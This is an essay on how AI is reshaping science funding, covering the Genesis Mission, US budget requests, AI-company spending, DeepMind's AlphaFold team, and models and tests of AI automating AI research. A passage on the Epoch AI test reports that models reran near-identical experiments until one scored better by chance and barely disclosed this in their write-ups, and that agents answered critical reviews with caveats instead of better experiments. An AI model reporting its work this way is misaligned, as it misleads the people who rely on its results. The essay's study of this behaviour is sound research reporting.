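President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American programme for AI in science, in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, although there is no agreed way to measure either. The Department of Energy is building a platform to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific instruments and datasets. In February 2026 the department published 26 research challenges, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

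On July 22 the government announced more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists goals including treatments for childhood cancer, a more reliable power grid, new materials, nuclear weapon components and discoveries from old telescope data. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects.

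Each agency's contribution is unclear. Mark Skinner, of the innovation policy organisation SSTI, reports that the Department of Energy's 278 projects alone will share up to $5 billion. He also lists $583 million from the NSF and more than $1.5 billion over two years from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). These sums total about $7 billion, so he and the White House may be counting different things.

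Much of the $5 billion probably isn't new money. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that it will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, whose total research funding the White House expects to fall. If the money isn't new, some of it would otherwise have paid for different research. Some of the awards last four years, but even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be only about 2.5% of federal R&D spending. In July 2026, the Department of Energy also announced more than $800 million in commitments from outside partners.

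The officials who run the programme deliberately favour problems that suit AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, writes in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) that the best candidates for today's AI have an enormous number of possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear measure of success. Protein structure prediction had all three, but even an important question about a rare disease with few recorded patients might have none.

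The NSF is offering $100 million for new datasets and spending $400 million on 20 laboratories in which AI can direct experiments remotely. The resulting data could make AI more useful in subjects it now handles badly, unless the NSF spends most of the money on subjects that already have good data.

### The White House plan of July 2026

*Science: A New Golden Age* came out the day before the $5 billion announcement. In it, Kratsios argues that the government should support individual scientists more and established institutions less. He recommends grants that follow researchers when they move, small grants that agencies award within a month, and grants that last five years or more. He also suggests "golden tickets", which let one reviewer back an unusual proposal that a panel would reject. These might counteract the preference for familiar work that Qian and colleagues found.

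In a memo attached to the report, Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, ask agencies to give a larger share of their money to the physical sciences, computer science, engineering and mathematics. Within the life sciences, they favour basic biology over the field as a whole. If agencies comply, funding would shift between disciplines.

Kratsios and Vought justify this shift mainly by citing competition with other countries and the needs of industries such as semiconductors, nuclear power and space. They also argue that biomedical breakthroughs have slowed despite large budget increases. None of these arguments depends on AI making a physicist more productive than a biologist.

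Their case for laboratories and equipment depends more on AI. Kratsios expects ideas to become abundant, leaving scientists short of instruments, experiments and places to build things. This is the bottleneck argument from Jones's model.

Graduate fellowships could also shift between fields. Kratsios praises the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which pays students directly and lets them choose where to study. He and Vought set no share for each discipline, but they tell agencies to use fellowships to train people for national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors. Unless agencies create more fellowships overall, students in other subjects would have fewer to compete for.

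The memo is guidance for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, so it can't yet have changed a full year's spending. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority had 90 days to submit plans, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The federal government spends about $200 billion a year on R&D, and Congress decides how much each agency gets.

### Proposed cuts for 2027

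The administration's budget request for 2027 would hurt many of the disciplines that the administration wants to favour in 2028. This table uses House Science Committee figures to show funding, in millions of dollars, for the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

| Agency and purpose | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
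|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF research | 7,177 | 7,177 | 2,982 | −58% |
| NSF science education | 1,172 | 938 | 428 | −54% |
| NSF major equipment and facilities | 234 | 251 | 173 | −31% |
| **NSF total** | **9,060** | **8,750** | **3,963** | **−55%** |
| NIST research and services | 857 | 1,249 | 729 | −42% |
| **NIST total** | **1,157** | **1,847** | **854** | **−54%** |

The totals include smaller items that the table leaves out. NIST's cut looks larger than it is because its 2026 budget included $663 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Excluding those projects, the cut would be about 28%.

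In 2024 the NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, mathematics, the physical sciences and the geosciences. Halving its budget would therefore hurt three of the areas that Kratsios and Vought want to expand. The NSF estimates that it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals, including fellowships, down from 18%.

The NSF's spending on AI would also fall below its 2025 level, to $655 million. AI would still get more than the agency's other priority areas, such as biotechnology ($249 million) and quantum science ($231 million), whose funding would also fall.

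Congress hasn't agreed to these cuts, and it would be a mistake to treat the 2027 request as the likely outcome. In early December 2026 the NSF and NIST were still running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 (Marcia Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). According to the American Institute of Physics, Senate appropriators have proposed modest increases for the NSF and for NASA's science programmes, but House appropriators have not. Congress also kept the NSF's research budget level in 2026 after the administration had asked for a deep cut.

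An approved budget doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. Kovac reports that when members of Congress asked Kratsios in July about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details. Michael Graham, a research administrator at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Boyle (2026), in *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear*, that laboratories weren't benefiting from a reasonable 2026 budget because NIH and NSF grants were arriving slowly. Budget tables may therefore not show shifts in funding when officials delay some grants and release others.

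### How much of this did AI cause?

AI doesn't explain the general cuts. The Trump administration began cutting science programmes in January 2025, ten months before it launched the Genesis Mission. The proposed NSF budget would also reduce AI spending, which suggests that the cuts aren't meant to pay for an expansion of AI.

Disputes over who chooses grants are also political. The administration proposed a rule that would give political appointees control over which proposals are funded, and thousands of scientists protested. The House later passed a stopgap bill to pause the change, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. Appointees could use this power to move money towards or away from AI, although AI is not the reason for the rule.

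NIST's request makes it possible to roughly separate the general cut from the priority given to AI. It covers three emerging technologies, whose combined budget would fall by 15%, from $203 million to $173 million. The middle column shows what each would get if all three were cut by the same proportion. The last column shows how much more or less each would get under the request, in millions of dollars.

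| Technology | 2026 enacted | 2027 after an equal cut | 2027 request | Shift between technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 56.0 | 47.7 | 73.0 | +25.3 |
| Quantum | 90.0 | 76.7 | 62.0 | −14.7 |
| Biotechnology | 57.0 | 48.6 | 38.0 | −10.6 |

A little over half of the losses in quantum technology and biotechnology would therefore come from the priority given to AI, and the rest from the general cut. This is the clearest case in the two agencies' budgets of AI gaining while other fields lose, but the amounts are tiny, and most of AI's increase would pay for staff to test AI systems rather than for scientists to use them.

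The Genesis Mission is the clearest case of AI redirecting public money, because the programme would not exist without AI. Researchers can propose work on many subjects, from cancer to astronomy, as long as they use AI. The programme may therefore change researchers' methods more than how much money each discipline gets. Estimating AI's effect on the division of funding would require tracking the same agencies' spending by field for several years and comparing fields with similar political support but different uses for AI.

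Some of the losses will last even if Congress rejects the cuts. About 10,000 people with doctorates in science and technology have left the federal government since Trump's reelection, according to Boyle. An agency can't replace that much experience in one year, the way it can restore a grant budget.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments started programmes at about the same time with much less money. Britain promised up to £137 million in its AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025. That month the European Union launched a €107 million pilot called RAISE to give scientists in member states better access to computing power, data and AI expertise. China's State Council had put science first among the uses of AI in its national "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan called for scientific AI models and better datasets. It also called for new methods in the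 social sciences, which the American programme largely leaves out.

The British and American programmes both prioritise biology, materials, fusion and quantum technology. If governments keep picking the same subjects because they suit AI, research effort could become more concentrated worldwide than it would appear from any one country's budget. Progress in those subjects might also become more correlated if their researchers rely on similar models.

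### AI-assisted research or data-poor fields?

The best argument for steering public money to AI-assisted research is that governments can pay for shared data and tools that benefit everyone. AlphaFold 2 is the strongest evidence, since it was trained on a public archive and then drew research towards neglected proteins. A company has little reason to pay for such an archive if its competitors can use it for free. Kratsios and Vought accordingly tell agencies to support datasets and scientific models that industry wouldn't build, and to avoid areas of AI research that already attract plenty of private capital.

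But AlphaFold 2 was unusually successful. The modest early gains at the biomedical funder are probably a better guide to what an ordinary AI project achieves, at least with the tools available when the funder's projects began. Those gains don't justify requiring every field to spend a fixed share of its money on AI.

The case for protecting data-poor fields is that research needs observations, and as Kratsios writes, "No amount of intelligence can conjure observations that do not yet exist." Scientists' growing backlogs of untested hypotheses are the strongest evidence that this limit already matters. The NIH's concentration of AI money on cancer, ageing and mental health is weaker evidence, because those areas might have dominated anyway.

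Protecting AI funding affects other research more when the total budget is falling. Suppose an agency spends $10 million of its $100 million budget on AI projects. If its budget falls to $45 million and it protects the AI money, funding for everything else drops from $90 million to $35 million. That is a 61% cut, compared with 55% if the agency cut all projects equally. Fields with little data would bear more of the loss just because they had fewer projects that qualified for protection.

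Funders can serve both aims by paying scientists in data-poor fields to collect data, even when the work doesn't use AI yet. An ecologist who spends ten years recording insects in a rainforest may produce nothing that an AI model can learn from until near the end. The five-year grants in the White House plan would suit this kind of work better than a competition for projects that already have a large dataset.

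## AI research as a competitor for money, people and computing power

Governments spend much less on AI for science than companies spend on AI itself. The companies' spending could draw effort away from other sciences or supply them with better tools. So far, AI companies seem to compete with other sciences for chips and some kinds of scientists, and much less for money.

### Company spending and public budgets

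According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much as the NSF's yearly budget about every four days.

Companies that mainly build AI models spend less, but their costs are rising fast. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. The company has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

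| Spending | Period | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | 2026, forecast | 720–740 |
| US federal R&D | One year | About 200 |
| R&D at American universities, all fields | Fiscal 2024 | 117.6 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | July to September 2026 | 17.5 |
| NSF budget | Fiscal 2026 | 8.75 |
| R&D at American universities, computer science | Fiscal 2024 | 4.0 |

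The table shows how much money companies can put into AI, but its sums measure different things and overstate spending on AI research. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and data centres serve paying customers as well as researchers. Anthropic's operating expenses include the cost of answering customers' questions and $2 billion of accounting charges for matching employees' donations.

Little of this money would otherwise have gone to other sciences. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, about half of what American universities spend on R&D in a year. But an investor who decides not to buy these shares will probably buy shares in another company rather than pay for research in a field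 such as botany.

AI companies do compete with other sciences when they use this money to buy things in limited supply, such as computing power. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic told investors that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. A university that rents chips by the month buys in the same market but cannot sign a contract worth billions.

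Investors could also lose patience with spending on AI. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, though worries about its search business contributed. If the companies cut this spending, they would need fewer chips and might lay off some of the scientists they have hired.

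### Doctorates, professors and chips

AI companies hire many people who would once have worked at universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, *Science*, 2023) reported that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that the number of AI professors hired by companies each year had risen eightfold since 2006.

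Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they probably understate the pull today. They also describe people who had already specialised in AI, and who stay in the field whether they join a company or a university. Other fields could still suffer when these graduates choose companies, because universities then have fewer people to teach AI to biologists and chemists or to work with them. A physicist who gives up physics to train language models is a more direct loss, but counts of AI graduates don't include such people.

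The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in people. Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' AI models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems direct experiments, prices an hour on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, at $2.50. At that price, running one for a year would cost about $22,000, so a laboratory that spent an entire $250,000 annual grant on them could keep 11 running.

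Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At $2.50 an hour per chip, that would run about 820,000 H100s for six months. The company uses other chips at other prices and needs many of them to serve customers, but running even a tenth of that number would cost far more than any university grant.

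This gap matters most for research that requires training a large model. Most scientists outside AI only need to use one, and a subscription costs very little. An ecologist may therefore hardly notice the shortage of chips, but a university group that wants to train its own model of ocean currents has to compete for them.

### DeepMind breaks up the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team*, the laboratory had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' authors to other work over the previous year, and nearly a quarter had left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, went to Anthropic in June, and two other core researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him.

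DeepMind confirmed the moves. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, some of the others joined projects built around Google's Gemini models, some moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and a few went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet also owns.

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, told the Financial Times that the company had concentrated on grand challenges for nine years and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind used to give each scientific problem its own team, but it is now building Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in general and to automate parts of research.

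Outside scientists thought DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team was reasonable. John Moult, who co-founded the protein prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 won, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* that DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed that test. Debora Marks, a Harvard computational biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still available, and independent groups are developing their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

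Moult also said that several related problems remain unsolved. Many proteins change shape as they work, and nobody can reliably predict those changes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. Money may help explain why DeepMind didn't keep the team on these problems. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Demis Hassabis's decision to make it widely available for free reportedly caused friction inside the company.

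On August 5 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. DeepMind's new leaders have said their main aim is to deliver the Gemini roadmap on the way to artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Meanwhile, some prominent AI researchers moved the other way. Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Its stated aim is to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet is investing in it and will supply computing power. Dean told the New York Times that the team could make choices outside a public company that weren't purely about profit.

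The break-up is good evidence that a company's priorities can end a line of research, but weaker evidence that AI is drawing researchers away from biology. The AlphaFold researchers built AI models before the change, and most of them probably still do. Someone who moves from proteins to fusion is also still working on a scientific problem. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so they can't all be a response to the events of 2026.

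### Feedback loops between AI and its own research

AI research could attract much more money, people and computing power if AI can do AI research, because each improvement would then help to produce the next. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback with an innovation network, much as Liu and Ma did for patents, but allows AI to take over part of the research in each sector.

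The model economy has four sectors. Software research gets more out of each chip, and hardware research gets more computing out of each dollar. General research covers all other research that raises productivity, from medicine to materials. The final output sector makes the goods and services that people buy, and part of its income pays for more chips and research.

Two loops connect these sectors. In the technological loop, better software and better chips make AI more capable, so it does more research on software and chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more computing power. Both loops have to overcome diminishing returns to research.

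AI's capacity, the total amount of work it can do, depends on software quality, the computing power that a dollar buys, and total spending. If AI does 10% of hardware research and its capacity rises by 1%, total hardware research rises by about 0.1%, assuming the number of human researchers stays the same.

How much better chips then become depends on a number, β (beta), which measures how fast returns diminish. If β is 0.2, a 1% improvement in chips uses up the benefit of 0.2% more research, so 0.1% more research eventually makes chips 0.5% better. That adds 0.5% to AI's capacity. The same reasoning for every sector gives the strength of the whole loop:

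F = y + s/β₁ + h/β₂ + g/β₃

Here y is the share of final output that AI produces, and s, h and g are the shares of software, hardware and general research that it does. β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the values of β for those three kinds of research. If F is 0.5, a 1% rise in capacity leads to further rises of 0.5%, then 0.25%, shrinking towards zero. If F is 1.3, the further rises are 1.3%, then 1.69%, and they keep getting larger. Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when F is above 1, because the growth rate then keeps rising.

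They set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The table shows what these values imply.

| Sector | β | Research needed to keep the same pace after technology doubles | Added to F if AI does 10% | Share that brings F to 1 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 15% more | 0.50 | 20% |
| Software research | About 1 | Twice as much | 0.10 | Nearly all |
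| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | 0.03 | Not possible |
| Final output | – | – | 0.10 | All |

AI would have to do only 20% of hardware research to bring growth to the threshold, because 0.2 divided by 0.2 is 1. It would have to do nearly all software research to have the same effect. Even if AI did all general research, F would rise by only about 0.32.

If AI does a little of the work in other sectors, it has to do less of the software research to reach the threshold. Automating 5% of the work in each of the other three sectors adds 0.32 to F, of which 0.25 comes from hardware. AI then has to do about 68% of software research instead of all of it. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. In a real economy,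 a constraint such as a shortage of energy or raw materials would stop growth before then.

### How much to trust the threshold for hardware

The result for hardware depends heavily on β. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do 40% of hardware research to reach the threshold by itself. Chips could easily become harder to improve as their parts approach the size of atoms.

It is also unclear what counts as automation. Chip designers have used software for much of their circuit layout for decades, without any explosion in growth. Either that software isn't automation in the model's sense, perhaps because it doesn't improve along with AI, or the 20% threshold is too low. Anyone measuring how close the threshold is would first have to decide which tasks to count.

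The formula also assumes that AI and people combine as in a geometric mean, which is Jones's case of θ = 0. If bottlenecks are stronger and the share of automated tasks stays fixed, further improvements in AI help less and less. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI keeps automating more tasks fast enough. It is hard to predict from theory whether this will happen, especially in hardware research, where people must build and test physical devices.

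### What an investor or a planner would fund first

Automating one percentage point of hardware research strengthens the loop five times as much as automating a point of software research, and more than 15 times as much as a point of general research. Automating hardware research first would therefore strengthen the loop most for the money, unless it costs more than five times as much per point as automating the other two.

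Hardware research might well add more to F per dollar than software research, even if each percentage point of automation costs more through hardware. Suppose that automating one more percentage point costs $1 billion in hardware research and $300 million in software research. Spending $1 billion would then add 0.05 to F through hardware and 0.033 through software. If the software point cost only $100 million, the same money would add 0.1 through software, twice as much as through hardware.

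Software research also brings results sooner than chip research, and the formula shows only whether growth will speed up, not how soon. A company can use a better training method within days, while a new kind of chip needs designs, tests and often a new factory. An investor who needs a return within a few years may therefore prefer software, and a company that already has its own code and chips can start at once. Automated chip research may also benefit every buyer of chips, including the company's rivals, which gives a private investor less reason to pay for it.

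The model suggests that AI research would draw more heavily on some sciences than on others. Physicists and materials scientists could find more work in chip research, while AI companies would have less use for soil scientists or marine biologists. General research, which includes most of science, contributes so little to the feedback loop that a planner who cared only about speeding up the loop would fund general research last.

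Few planners would have that aim. A health ministry wants fewer people to die of cancer, and F doesn't measure that. General research also accounts for most of the benefits people expect from growth, so putting it last would delay the benefits that justify the investment. A government that thinks explosive growth would be dangerous could use the same formula to decide what to watch. It would watch chip research most closely, since a modest amount of automation might matter most there.

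### How much AI research can AI do?

AI companies' own accounts suggest that AI already does a great deal of their research work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use their GPT-5.6 Sol model at every stage of development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without human help. AI's decisions looked worse in three outside tests from 2026 than in the companies' accounts.

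Jaffe and Sherburn tested skill at designing experiments separately from skill at programming. An AI model or a human expert decided which experiments to run on a machine learning problem, and a second AI system, the same one each time, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The eight problems included choosing data to train a model on and making a model resist harmful prompts. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

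Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

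The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't sped up. AI has therefore become faster at reaching good solutions, while the solutions themselves have improved more slowly.

These problems had a clear score that the models could check at any time, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic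 model, rarely repeated a run.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anything more original. A harder test of originality has to compare AI with a human invention.

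*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing to develop a new way to refine a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had published too recently for either model to have learned about it, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

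GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely disclosed this or left it out. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out a difficult idea was also a bottleneck.

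In the most open-ended test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

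The agents proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. When automated reviewers repeatedly told them that the work wasn't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of doing better experiments. They left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

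Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. The agents also ran on Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of only 0.84 in TasteVal, so newer models might do better. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

All three tests suggest that AI can do most of the programming in AI research and a growing part of the experimental design, while people are still better at choosing questions and judging results. None of the tests measures s, the formula's term for the share of software research that AI does. A multiplier of 2.3 measures efficiency, and it could rise tenfold without AI taking over any new tasks. I therefore can't estimate s from these results, except to say that it is probably well below 1.

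The tests also don't cover hardware research, where a much smaller share would be enough to reach the threshold. A study of what AI does in chip companies would show more about how close the economy is to that threshold than another test of machine learning would.

If AI does take over more AI research, AI companies may compete less with other sciences for people and more for computing power. A company that can get an experiment designed for $282 instead of $9,123 has less reason to outbid a university for a physicist but more reason to outbid it for chips, because every automated researcher needs computing power both to operate and to run experiments.

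### Do other fields get the investment back?

Defenders of heavy spending on AI reply that it gives other fields better tools in return. AlphaFold 2, which a company paid for and biologists used for free, is a good example. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes near-exponential growth in scientists' use of AI models for well over a decade, across nearly all sciences.

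Growing use of AI doesn't prove that a field has gained overall, because the field may also have lost people and computing power. If AI companies hire away 10% of a field's researchers, the remaining 90% must become about 11% more productive to make up for the loss. Scientists in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week. If they really do 40 hours' work in 33, their field could lose about one researcher in six and still do as much. The loss it could absorb is probably smaller, because checking AI's output takes up part of the saved time.

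Averages like these can hide large differences between fields. Chemists and statisticians may both get good tools, but statisticians may lose many more colleagues to AI. To test whether fields gain more from AI research than they lose to it, economists could track how many scientists leave each field for AI companies and compare the fields' later progress. They would need to measure progress by discoveries that others confirm and use, since AI also makes papers easier to write. The case for a net gain would look strong if fields that lost many people still progressed faster than before, and weak if only fields that lost few people did.

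The price and availability of computing would be a second sign. If AI companies' spending on chips eventually makes computing cheaper for everyone, university groups should be able to train larger models with the same grant. If the companies instead buy new chips as fast as factories can make them, those groups will keep paying high prices to rent chips for short periods.

DeepMind has changed its strategy and is betting that a general system based on Gemini can do more for science than separate teams such as AlphaFold's. The bet will succeed only if scientists in several fields use the system to make discoveries they couldn't have made with ordinary chatbots, and if DeepMind offers it on terms that universities can afford. The reported friction over giving AlphaFold away is a reason to doubt that DeepMind will offer such terms.

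## A century of progress in a decade: would all fields advance together?

Some forecasters expect general-purpose AI to speed up research so much that the world makes a century's worth of progress in ten years, though even they don't expect every field to speed up equally. Fields that advance at very different rates could still speed up and slow down at the same times if they all depend on the same AI.

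### From AI labour to a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed version of the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to do the same work. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work done per unit of computing power grows about tenfold, because models of a given ability need less computing power to run each year. Together these trends multiply AI's research effort by about 25 each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI's grows about 600 times as fast (2,400% compared with 4%).

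Growth in AI's research effort makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably match the research work of all humans within two decades, and perhaps within a few years. After that, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI's.

By one estimate, a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort. A tenfold rise isn't enough, because discoveries get harder to make as a field advances and because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If effort must grow 4% a year just to keep progress steady, a century of progress at the usual pace takes a 50-fold rise. Making the same progress ten times as fast takes at least ten times as much effort at every step, so by the end of the decade effort must be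 at least 500 times its starting level.

The table shows their two scenarios for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

| Growth each year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of AI software | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| **AI research effort after ten years** | **10 million-fold** | **About 100 trillion-fold** |

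MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of 1,000, so their conclusion would hold despite large errors in the growth rates.

The allowance for experiments is the weaker step because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for experiments that scientists can't run. If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones believes, they limit how much faster research can go, and no amount of AI thinking, even a thousandfold surplus, can raise that limit.

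MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work on designing the most useful experiments. They add that people could move from desk work to laboratories, and that robots could later join them. All of this would help, but only the extra people and robots would increase the number of experiments, and both would take years.

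### How to average fast and slow fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Jones, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics and drug development. But they argue that a century of progress in a decade is still possible, because overall progress is an average across fields. Fast enough progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for no progress at all in medicine.

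Whether AI delivers a century of progress in a decade depends on how one averages across fields. Suppose half of all fields advance 20 times as fast as before and the other half don't speed up at all. The ordinary average speedup is 10.5, or 105 years of progress in a decade. The harmonic mean, which suits goals that need progress in every field, is only 1.9, or 19 years of progress. If mathematics sped up and medicine didn't, a mathematician and a patient with heart disease could reasonably disagree about whether the decade had delivered a century of progress.

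Human decision-making might speed up the least. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the accelerated decade to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Biology and the limits of intelligence

Amodei is more optimistic about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as people alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

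He doesn't expect intelligence to remove every obstacle. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between theories they already have, and nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. Laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, and the laws of physics limit what anyone can build. Some of these limits loosen with time. For example, AI could help biologists develop a cell test that replaces an animal test.

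Amodei's case rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks enough talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often, partly because the same few people keep making them and partly because many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes.

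Neither observation is strong evidence that progress in biology is limited by talent. Scientists who have made one major discovery usually get more money and better equipment for the next. The delay with CRISPR wasn't only a failure of imagination, because biologists first had to find out what it did in bacteria, and the decisive experiment didn't come until 2007.

Amodei doubts that biology could make a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials. Trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked so well that regulators approved them in about nine months. If AI finds drugs that work equally well, regulators could approve each one in about a year, and many could be in trials at once.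 But researchers haven't yet seen a shift in drug development after AlphaFold 2. A treatment meant to slow ageing would still need a long trial however well it worked, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts its effect.

### AI research first, then robots and the other sciences

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects fields to speed up one after another. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of a 2024 series called *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI will automate AI research first because people can do that job entirely on a computer. AI systems equivalent to 100 million researchers could then make a decade's worth of improvements to AI software in a year. The resulting AI would take over other desk work and solve the remaining problems in robotics, which he thinks are mostly software problems. Robots and AI would then speed up the other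 sciences, and finally industry. He expects technological change in the 2030s to be comparable to that of the whole 20th century.

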